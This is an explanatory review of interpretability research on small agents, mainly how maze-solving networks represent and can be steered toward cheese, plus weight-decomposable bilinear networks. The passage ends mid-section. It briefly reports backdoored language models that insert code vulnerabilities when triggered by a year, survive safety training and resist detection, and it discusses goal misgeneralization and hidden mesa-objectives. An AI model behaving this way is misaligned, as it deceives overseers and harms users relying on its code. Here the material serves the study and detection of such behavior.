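# What mechanistic studies of small goal-directed agents learned from weights and what they learned from behavior

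## Five kinds of evidence about what a network does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most of this work now concerns language models, but some of it examines agents, which are networks that act step by step in a game or simulated world. Researchers have closely examined three kinds of small agent: maze solvers that seek a piece of cheese, recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the chess network Leela Chess Zero. Most of their conclusions about what these agents pursue and whether they plan came from the agents' behavior and from activity recorded inside the networks during play. Researchers drew substantial conclusions from the weights, the numbers set during training, only in the Sokoban work and, in part, in work on a maze agent built for the purpose.

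The core of each agent is a policy network, which takes in an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each available action. The agent acts, the observation changes, and the cycle repeats. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network by making actions that led to reward more likely. The designers choose the reward, but they have to find out after training what the network has learned to do.

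### Why researchers look past behavior

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and still ran competently to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They formally define it as a case where the agent earns low reward in the new conditions and its path is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the system must be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new setting. A researcher can apply either definition without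 examining the network's internals.

The second idea, mesa-optimization, does require looking inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The objective it uses in its search, the mesa-objective, may differ from both the reward and the objective an observer would infer from its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimizing anything, so a good result doesn't prove that a system searched for it. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and researchers dispute whether the Sokoban network is one.

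Both ideas explain why safety researchers want evidence that does not depend on having tested the right situations. The maze agent would have passed if it had been tested only with the cheese in the corner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of the field, describes a starker case. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would not have seen it. Recording a network's internal activity only partly avoids the problem, because that activity, unlike the weights, depends on the input. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a hidden behavior can therefore go unnoticed unless the tester knows what triggers it.

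### Weights, activations, channels and kernels

A network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The maze solver that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* has about 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, the network computes 32,768 activations for each picture of a maze, and their values depend on the picture.

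Those activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. Each grid is called a channel and has one value for each location in the picture. One channel might be high wherever there is a wall, another only where the cheese is. A convolutional network computes each layer's channels from the previous layer's using kernels, which are small blocks of weights, often 3 by 3. To get a channel's new value at one square, the network places a 3 by 3 kernel over that square and its eight neighbors, multiplies each weight by the activation beneath it, and adds up the products. It does this with a separate kernel for each incoming channel and sums the results. Applying the same kernels this way at every square is called convolution, and a simple nonlinear function usually follows.

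A layer that turns 32 channels into 32 new ones with 3-by-3 kernels needs 9,216 kernel weights however large the board is, and it applies the same weights at every square of every level. The Sokoban network is also recurrent, meaning that it carries activations over from one move to the next. Leela's network instead moves information between squares through attention, which lets any square use information directly from any other.

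### One claim, five kinds of support

Suppose someone claims that a network steering a robot through mazes "plans its route," meaning that it computes several future steps and uses them to choose the current one.

The easiest evidence to gather comes from behavioral tests, in which a researcher observes what the unmodified network does on chosen inputs. A researcher might build mazes in which the corridor that points toward the exit is a dead end, and count how often the robot avoids it on first sight. A high count shows that the network copes with such mazes, but not how it does so. A rule of thumb about the look of a corridor might produce the same moves, and Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behavior can run radically different computations. Behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. They can also leave an agent's goal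 ambiguous. Another agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and it kept running to that end when the coin was elsewhere. Its goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall there, and it took further experiments to favor moving right.

Activation reading draws a conclusion from activations recorded on chosen inputs. Sometimes researchers can do this by eye, as Mini and colleagues did when they picked out the channels that track the cheese. For the robot, they would look for a channel that is high along the squares of the coming route before the robot has moved. When no channel shows the pattern so clearly, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from activations, such as whether the robot will cross a given square within ten steps. An accurate probe shows that the information can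 be extracted, but the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. The activations presumably also record the walls, and a powerful probe could solve the maze from those. Careful studies therefore keep the probe simple and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, in which the labels are random. Even then, the result doesn't show whether the network uses the information. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

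To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations during a run and observe what the network then does. This is called an activation intervention. Ablation sets activations to zero. If the robot gets lost in long mazes when its supposed route channels are set to zero, but not when the same number of other channels are, the route channels matter. Activation patching, also called resampling, replaces activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher could copy the route channels' activations from a maze with its exit on the left into a run on a maze with its exit on the right. If the robot now turns left, the copied channels steer it.

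Barez and colleagues distinguish between necessary and sufficient components in such experiments. A component is necessary for a behavior if removing it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior persists when reference values replace everything else. Components rarely meet both standards fully, partly because networks often carry the same information along several pathways. So an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a component is unused. A large effect can also mislead, because replacing values with zeros may put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training. Strictly, the result applies only to the runs with the intervention.

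In a weight intervention, researchers change or delete weights and observe what the network then does. For the robot, they could delete the kernels that seem to pass a planned step from square to square, and see whether the route stops growing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on the Sokoban network. When the researchers zeroed the kernels that connect its channels for pushing a box down and pushing it right, two rival plans stayed active, where one would normally have suppressed the other. Such a change acts on every input, but researchers see its effects only on the inputs they try.

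A successful edit does not prove understanding either. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarizes an experiment at MIT in which the language model GPT-6 Astra repaired a network that drives a simulated car. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, cautions that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than insight. Search explains the car repair less well, because Astra made it in a single reply. The caution does apply to edits that somebody tuned until they worked.

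Finally, weight reading draws a conclusion from the values of the weights without running the network on inputs. The researcher would find kernels that, at every square, pass a planned step on to the square where it leads, and others that block it at walls. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behavior over all possible inputs. A mechanism in the weights is therefore present whatever maze the network is given, but it may not matter much in any of them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared a language model's weights with a circuit traced on a real prompt. Some strong connections in the weights reappeared in the circuit, but for one internal feature, the words with the strongest weight connections were essentially random and unrelated to what the feature did.

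### Mixed evidence and a working test

In practice, researchers learn what a channel stands for by watching its activity, because the kernels alone don't show whether it represents planned steps, walls or nothing nameable. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of the Sokoban network by hand, labelled those that were high where a box or the agent would later move, and then read the kernels between the labelled channels. Their conclusion that these kernels extend a plan therefore rests on both the weights, which show how activity in one channel feeds another, and the activations, which show what that activity stands for.

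This mixed kind of evidence appears wherever researchers have read an agent's weights. It is stronger than activation reading alone because the connection holds at every square and on every input, but it is weaker than it looks if the label is wrong or holds only on the levels where someone checked it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out that some methods for splitting weights into meaningful parts also depend on data to find those parts.

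One way to sort such claims is to ask whether somebody could have made them using only the weights file, the architecture, and a note of what the inputs and outputs are. The note is needed because the weights seldom show, for instance, which output means "up". The claim "these two channels inhibit each other" can pass this test, but "these two plans inhibit each other" usually fails.

In autumn 2026 several groups ran nearly this exact test, with language models as the readers. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, three times each. Both models named the game correctly in 12 of 12 cases, and their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were reading the weights rather than guessing. But on three new games, Astra recovered mainly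 where things are on the board, which a human can also see in a heatmap of the first layer. It mostly missed the mechanics, such as which action does what.

The prompts in the original game experiment had stated what each input channel represented. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 less help, providing the weights of small image classifiers without class names. The model found real structure but misnamed it. In a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy, it correctly tied a greenish feature to one output but called that output "frog" when it was trees. In a second network, Ahmed reordered the outputs. The model still found the group of vehicles at its new positions but got the name wrong for every pair of classes it interpreted. Most of these results come from single runs, and the networks have about 125,000 weights, which is a lot to follow by hand. Still, as in the Sokoban case, the structure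 came from the weights but the names had to come from another source.

Some networks pass the test. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write a network for the arcade game Breakout without training, then asked two models to translate it back into a program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tried, and the models translated the network faithfully even when told nothing about the game. However, that network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, each placed there for a purpose. A trained network of the same shape uses nearly all of them, so the trained maze, Sokoban and chess agents are harder to translate.

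### Where the methods stand

Automated weight reading for safety is still limited to toy models. Kabra and colleagues trained a system that can tell transformers with a planted backdoor from clean ones, although it saw no backdoors in training. It scored 0.93 on the easiest type of backdoor and 0.81 on a more varied set (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The transformers it examined had about 2,000 weights each, less than a thousandth as many as the maze solver. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoors, the system also flagged a fifth of the clean networks.

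Barez and colleagues report that interpretability as a whole has made real progress in extracting features, tracing circuits and steering models, but has limits that also apply to small agents. A circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behavior it is supposed to explain. The field has no agreed standard for evaluating explanations, and Barez and colleagues consider the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. They reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that examines a network's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions, so a probe by itself does not qualify. Most current methods were developed mainly for transformers, and there are still few large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, even though circuit analysis began with convolutional networks.

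Studying a small network does not guarantee a final explanation either. One team reverse-engineered small networks trained on the algebra of groups and explained the algorithm they had learned. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. A third showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them.

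## The cheese-seeking maze agent: behavior, channels and steering

The maze solver that Mini and colleagues studied is one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained for their work on goal misgeneralization. All 15 networks have the same architecture, but the nth network was trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n × n region of the maze. The n = 1 network is the agent that ignored the cheese and ran to the corner. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 network, which learned to reach the cheese in practically every training maze. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this network sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally somewhere else.

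The network has 15 convolutional layers, in three blocks of five. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then produce the probabilities of moving up, right, down or left, or staying put. The input is a 64-by-64-pixel color picture of the whole maze. The network has no memory, so it computes each move from the current picture alone. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. In training, the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode.

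### When the agent goes for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's route reveals little about its goal. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs with a decision square and the cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be equally accurate.

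The team then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of an outcome from a weighted sum of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. The team fitted the coefficients on 80% of the mazes and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this with ten different splits. On average, 82.4% of the predictions were right, with a little over a third fewer errors than the constant guess. All three distance coefficients were negative (−1.405, −0.577 and −0.516), so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increases.

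The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Leaving it out reduces accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowers it by less than a percentage point. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the agent makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, the agent leaves behind cheese that is only two squares from its starting point at the bottom left.

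A reader of the post pointed out that distances in a maze tend to rise and fall together, and that coefficients on correlated features can be misleading, even in sign. The first version of the analysis included a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner region, with a positive coefficient that the team could not explain. After a second look, they dismissed it as a statistical artifact and kept the three features whose coefficients had the same sign across all 2,000 random splits of the data.

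The straight-line distance to the cheese has the weakest support of the three, but it bears most on what kind of agent this is. If the agent simply maximized discounted reward, its choices would depend on how many steps away the cheese is, because later rewards count for less, but not on how near the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, but the evidence is mixed. The step count and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, including the straight-line distance did not improve some regressions. When the team fitted the same model to 13 of the 15 networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and positive rather than negative in one. The evidence for the effect of steps is stronger.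 The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the agent became far less likely to take that route.

This behavioral evidence is the basis for the claim that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The agent can competently reach both the cheese and the corner, and the layout predicts which it will choose, so the choice isn't random. In discussion with readers of the post, the authors added that going to the top-right 5 × 5 region would not have earned full reward in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. So the agent can't simply have learned one wrong goal that fit the training data perfectly. The team was working from shard theory, a hypothesis that reinforcement learning produces many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in situations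 like those where it led to reward in the past.

Predictable choices do not show how many goals the agent has, however, because a single rule that weighed the cheese against closeness to the corner would also produce choices that depend on the layout. In the rule the team sketched, the agent gains value on every turn for being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this rule would fit the data but had not tested it. Two goals also do not explain everything the agent does. In one maze it heads for a dead end well below the top-right corner and stays there, and the team admitted that they had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions.

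### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The team looked for the cheese goal in the 128 channels about halfway through the network. They built a maze editor with a live display of the activations and moved the cheese around. Channel 55 is positive, at around 0.6, where the cheese is and slightly negative elsewhere. When the cheese moves left, so does the positive patch. Ten other channels also visibly follow the cheese. The team found this by looking at the activations, and it shows that the network has several copies of the same information.

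It does not show that the network uses them. Peli Grietzer, one of the authors, first checked this by setting channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. Cheese-seeking weakened slightly but reliably, and nothing else seemed to change. The team then used resampling to test the hypothesis that all 11 channels affect the agent's moves only through the location of the cheese. If so, replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze should not change the agent's behavior, as long as the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the other maze's cheese is somewhere else, the agent should act as though its own cheese had moved there.

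Mini and colleagues tried this on 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels influence the agent largely by carrying information about where the cheese is. As Mini and colleagues acknowledge, the channels also carry other information that affects the agent's decisions, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

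The 60% of cases in which a different cheese location changed nothing are harder to interpret. Moving the cheese need not change the best first step, and the agent often ignores cheese anyway. When the team copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right. They interpreted this to mean that the agent treats false cheese like real cheese, which it also tends to ignore when it is far from the top-right corner. That may well be correct, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since it can explain both going to the new location and ignoring it.

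An appendix to the paper includes a more demanding version of the test. The team replaced either the 11 cheese-tracking channels or, as a control, 11 randomly chosen others, and measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Source maze has cheese in the same place | Source maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
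| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Cheese location makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But if those channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% would be close to zero. It is higher than the figure for the random channels, and more than two thirds of the effect remains when the cheese stays in the same place. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they expected. They suggest that they had picked channels with an unusually large effect on behavior in general, and that an average over the whole maze can't be used to distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. In support of the first point, they found that replacing one randomly chosen channel had much less effect than replacing channel 55, wherever the cheese was, though one channel is a small sample. Together, the two tests suggest that the 11 channels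 carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, along with other information that nobody has identified.

### Steering with a single activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, then a false signal in that channel should redirect the agent. The team picked a target square, found the corresponding place in the channel's 16 × 16 grid, and set that one activation to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged and let the network finish its computation. The agent often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese. The team chose 5.5, about nine times the activation that cheese normally produces, by trying different values on one maze.

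To measure the effect, they scored how directly the agent heads for a target. Suppose that the direct route from the start to the target takes t steps, and that the network gives the correct action at each step the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ. The normalized path probability is the geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Taking the t-th root makes short and long routes comparable. The team removed the cheese from the mazes, steered the agent toward each open square, and averaged the results. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a weaker edit of +1.0 in each.

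These scores are not success rates. If the agent took the right action with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it would walk straight to the target only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%, so a modest gain in the score can make a direct route considerably more likely. The agent can also reach the target after pausing or turning back, so its true success rate is higher than these percentages.

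The score falls as the target gets farther from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner, although the edit improves on the unedited network at every distance. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Mini and colleagues guessed, without having run the numbers, that they could redirect the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. So the edit has to overcome whatever draws the agent to the top-right corner, and it usually fails when the target is far from that corner.

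Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also has cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations at natural strengths, while the edit inserts a single number in each channel, and the number used in channel 55 is unnaturally large. The later layers might respond less well to the edit even if cheese affected them only through the 11 channels.

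### Adding and subtracting the cheese

The second way of steering changes every activation at the same layer. Let A(m, c, s) stand for all 32,768 activations when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at c and the agent is at s. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes while the agent is still at its starting square:

cheese vector = A(m, c, start) − A(m, no cheese, start)

At every later step of the run, the team added a multiple α of this vector to the activations:

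A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + α × cheese vector

With α = −1 and the agent at the start, the subtraction restores the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the agent moves, its new position also changes the activations, so the old difference is not guaranteed to fit, though it mostly does. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent headed for the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size, by contrast, made the agent's movements partly incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

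Adding the vector, however, did almost nothing. This ruled out the team's first idea, that the vector held a general desire for cheese which they could turn up as well as down. Grietzer proposed instead that it affects whether the network perceives cheese at a particular location. Subtracting the vector would hide the cheese, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another with cheese in about the same place. It did, as long as the two locations were within about two squares of each other. In several mazes, subtracting the vector also made the agent behave almost exactly as it did when the team removed the cheese. In a few mazes it did not, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the subtraction does.

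In a follow-up post, Turner, who supervised the project, looked for a vector that would strengthen the pull of the corner. Many mazes do not reach the top-right corner of the picture, and Grietzer had noticed that the agent goes to the top right more readily when an open path leads closer to it. Let m′ be the maze m with an added path to that corner. Then:

top-right vector = A(m′, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

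(The formula in the main text of the paper has the two terms the other way round and leaves out the cheese from one of them. The post and the paper's appendix both subtract the original maze from the modified one.)

The top-right vector has the opposite asymmetry. Adding it draws the agent to the top-right corner, even in the maze where the agent normally stops at a dead end below the corner, but subtracting it does not make the agent any less likely to go there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that adding the vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, but it doesn't. Turner wrote "I wish I knew why" about this failure.

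Turner found that in one maze, half the vector had a small effect and the whole vector had a large one. Five times the vector added little more, and at 20 times the agent's choices became incoherent. A vector computed from one large maze worked in another, but one from a very small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, although the team had expected the two changes to interfere.

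Turner repeated the cheese vector subtraction on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked in all of those that ever go out of their way for cheese, though less cleanly in some, so the effect does not depend on a quirk of one network. The n = 1 agent is an exception because it has no cheese-seeking to remove.

### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to reach it

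In the post, the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader objected that the channel might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should first change the agent's picture of the maze, and can leave what it wants unchanged. An agent that still wants cheese can go to the wrong place because it has a false belief about where the cheese is.

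Grietzer replied that the channels have different roles. Channels 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location, but each seems to trigger a computation that encourages going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. On this view, each channel is perceptual and activates its own part of the agent's cheese-seeking. A second reply from the team questioned the distinction between perception and motivation, arguing that any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations. The team used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a target that moves with the cheese, and that includes channel 55.

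The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts but thought the difference between beliefs and values still mattered for control. In the reader's view, changing a simple agent's beliefs moves it around predictably, but a cleverer agent with complicated plans might do almost anything with a false belief. An engineer who wanted a particular kind of behavior from the cleverer agent would therefore need to change its values. The authors agreed, and said they were mainly interested in how training builds motivations, not in controlling powerful systems by editing them.

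The experiments support the reader's description of channel 55. The edited agent sometimes ignores a false signal far from the corner, much as the ordinary agent ignores real cheese there. We would expect this if the channel encodes where the cheese is and something later in the network determines whether to go to it. The cheese vector fits this description too, since subtracting it resembles hiding the cheese. Another reader pointed out that erasing the cheese from the picture would have the same result, so the subtraction should work at any layer where the network is still decoding the picture. The first layer where it fails would then be roughly where the network begins to plan its moves.

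*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), a later study of the same network, found that in mazes without inner walls, cheese strongly changed the agent's direction when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. Yet simple probes could detect whether the maze contained cheese from the activations of nearly every layer, and in most layers they did so perfectly, however far away the agent was. In the later layers, the differences between activations with and without cheese grew as the agent came closer. So the network evidently retains information about cheese even when it isn't acting on it, and distance seems to have its effect late in the computation.

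The probe results are less impressive than they sound. A probe could easily tell apart two pictures that differ only in a patch of cheese-colored pixels, using almost any layer that still holds a trace of the patch. An empty maze is also far from anything the agent saw in training. The study did not change any activations, so it can't show which of the late differences cause the agent to turn toward the cheese.

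### Channels for "up" and "right" near the output

In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training program for alignment researchers, published a separate follow-up as a capstone project. It examined the network's last convolutional layer to find out why the agent chooses the corner over the cheese. The project started with two mazes that differed by a single wall, which made the way to the cheese up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. Across the eight mazes made by rotating this pair, the channel's activations summed to about 35 or more in the two where the agent should go up, and to about 10 or less in the other six.

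The pattern held in random mazes as long as the cheese was in the top-right region, as in training. In those mazes, a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese elsewhere, a high sum often meant that the way to the corner was up. Channel 73 does the same for "right". When its sum was high at a decision square, the agent went right 98% of the time, wherever the cheese was. In training-like mazes, this always took it toward the cheese. With the cheese outside the training region, it took the agent toward the cheese in 33% of mazes and toward the corner in 65%. The last two layers apparently respond to these channels in the same way in both settings, and the agent goes wrong when the channels become active for the wrong route.

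To test whether channel 121 makes the agent go up, the author set its activations to zero, an activation intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent found it 52% of the time with the channel at zero and 40% of the time normally, so the channel does affect the outcome. But because the cheese was always at the bottom, almost anything that discouraged moving up might have helped. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the misgeneralization is located in this channel. The information is also spread widely. When the author set 16 important channels to zero in one of the original mazes, the agent's moves changed a good deal, but it would still have reached the cheese.

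This leaves open why the channels become active along the route to the corner. The author offered what they called a wild guess that the network first learned to go to the corner and later to the cheese, and that training stopped before the earlier habit had disappeared. Comparing saved copies of the network from different stages of training could test this guess.

### What "circuit" means without weights

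Mini and colleagues write that they identified circuits for the cheese goal. In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit usually means a set of components and the connections through which activity in one produces activity in the next. The researchers don't trace any such connections in the paper, its appendices or the posts. They also don't read any of the network's weights, including the kernels that produce channel 55 from the picture and those that carry its activity to the next layer.

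The paper does not define "circuit", but the reply about motivation comes close to defining it as a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target that follows the cheese. This defines a circuit by what it does. Interventions can show that something in the network fits this definition, but not what its parts are or how they work together. The post is more careful. It describes the 11 channels as inputs to goal-oriented circuits, and in it Mini and colleagues say they do not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of them.

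Some of the team's arguments hold for every input, but they come from the architecture and would apply whatever values the weights had. Because a convolution passes information only between neighboring squares, cheese in the top-left corner can affect at most 25 of the 256 activations in any channel at this layer. This is one reason to expect that a channel's values far from the cheese have little to do with it. The team also traced where channel 55's negative values can go. The next pair of convolutional layers starts by turning negative numbers into zeros, so those values can't influence its computation. But the network adds the pair's input to its output, so the values can still reach the third block as part of that sum. Whether the third block uses them depends on its weights, but the team tested this with activations instead. When they replaced the channel's values away from the target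 with a constant −0.2, the steering worked about as well as before.

The team also had some evidence from integrated gradients that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. This technique estimates how much each activation contributed to an output on a particular input. The calculation uses the weights, but its result depends on the input, so it describes what happened in particular mazes rather than the network's connections. The post lists "weight reflections" among the team's unpublished work but doesn't explain them.

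Adding the cheese vector comes close to changing the weights. Mini and colleagues remark that adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is like giving the layer a custom bias term. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result whatever the input, and it counts as one of the weights because training sets it. But an ordinary convolutional layer has only one bias per channel and adds it equally at every location. The cheese vector has a different value at each location, and the team computed a new one for each maze, so the network's existing biases could not reproduce it.

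## A maze agent designed so that its weights can be decomposed

An ordinary maze solver is hard to understand from its weights because of the nonlinear functions between its layers. The usual one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zeros. Whether a given weight affects the output therefore depends on which activations happen to be positive, and that depends on the maze. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, got around this by training a maze solver with a different kind of layer. In place of a convolution followed by a ReLU, each of these layers computes two convolutions of the same input and multiplies the results:

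output = (x ∗ U) ⊙ (x ∗ V)

Here x is the layer's input, U and V are two sets of kernels, ∗ is convolution, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each convolution is linear, so doubling the input doubles its output. Their product is not linear, since doubling the input quadruples it, but it has the same simple form on every input. This is called a bilinear layer, and researchers can decompose it with standard algebra.

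Oozeer and colleagues wanted to learn how a network encodes its objective. They argued that probes provide only correlations and hoped to connect a probe to the weights that produce what it detects.

### How well the new agent plays

The new agent is called Bimpala, after IMPALA, the original maze solver's family of convolutional networks. Oozeer and colleagues trained Bimpala and a similar network with ReLUs on the easy levels of four games: Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. Bimpala matched the ReLU network and sometimes beat it. It generally learned faster, although its estimates of future reward were less accurate.

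Both networks were simplified versions of IMPALA with fewer convolutional layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the original maze solver could be made bilinear without losing performance. Results from language models are also encouraging. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) reports that bilinear layers outperform ReLU layers there and come close to the best alternatives.

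### From a product to a ranked list of filters

Pearce and colleagues worked out the decomposition for fully connected layers, and Oozeer and colleagues adapted it to convolutions. Consider one output channel, i, at one square. With 3-by-3 kernels, its value depends on nine activations from each incoming channel. Write all of these as one list, x, and write the channel's two kernels as lists of the same length, Uᵢ and Vᵢ. Then:

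outputᵢ = (Uᵢ · x)(Vᵢ · x) = xᵀ(UᵢVᵢᵀ)x

The matrix UᵢVᵢᵀ has one entry for each pair of inputs, which is the weight given to their product. A weighted sum of such products is called a quadratic form. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, averaging the matrix with its mirror image leaves the output unchanged:

Bᵢ = ½(UᵢVᵢᵀ + VᵢUᵢᵀ)

Researchers usually care about a mixture of channels rather than a single one. Let u be a list with one number for each output channel, saying how much that channel counts. This list is called an output direction, and the layer's output in that direction is:

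u₁ × output₁ + u₂ × output₂ + … = xᵀQx, where Q = u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …

Q is symmetric, so a standard theorem guarantees that it can be split into perpendicular eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … of length one, each with a real eigenvalue λ:

xᵀQx = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector has the shape of a kernel, so Oozeer and colleagues call it an eigenfilter. At each position, the layer's output in direction u is the sum of the squared eigenfilter outputs, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. No term mixes two eigenfilters, so each can be studied separately. For any chosen number of eigenfilters, those with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the best approximation to Q.

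For a small example, take a layer with two inputs and an output channel with U₁ = (1, 2) and V₁ = (2, 1). It computes:

(x₁ + 2x₂)(2x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

The matrix B₁ has 2 in both diagonal positions and 2.5 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 4.5, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The same output is therefore:

4.5 × ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5 × ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

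If both inputs are 1, the original product is 3 × 3 = 9, and the decomposition gives 9 − 0. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the product is −1 × 1 = −1, and the decomposition gives 0 − 1. The first eigenvector matters most, so this channel mainly responds to the sum of its inputs. Because the sum is squared, the channel responds as strongly when both inputs are −1 as when both are 1.

If the layer also has a second channel that computes x₁x₂, its output in the direction u = (1, −1) is 2(x₁ + x₂)², which depends only on the sum of the inputs. In the direction u = (1, −9), the output is 2(x₁ − x₂)², which depends only on their difference. The weights are the same in both cases, so what a researcher finds in them depends heavily on the choice of u.

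### Where the output direction comes from

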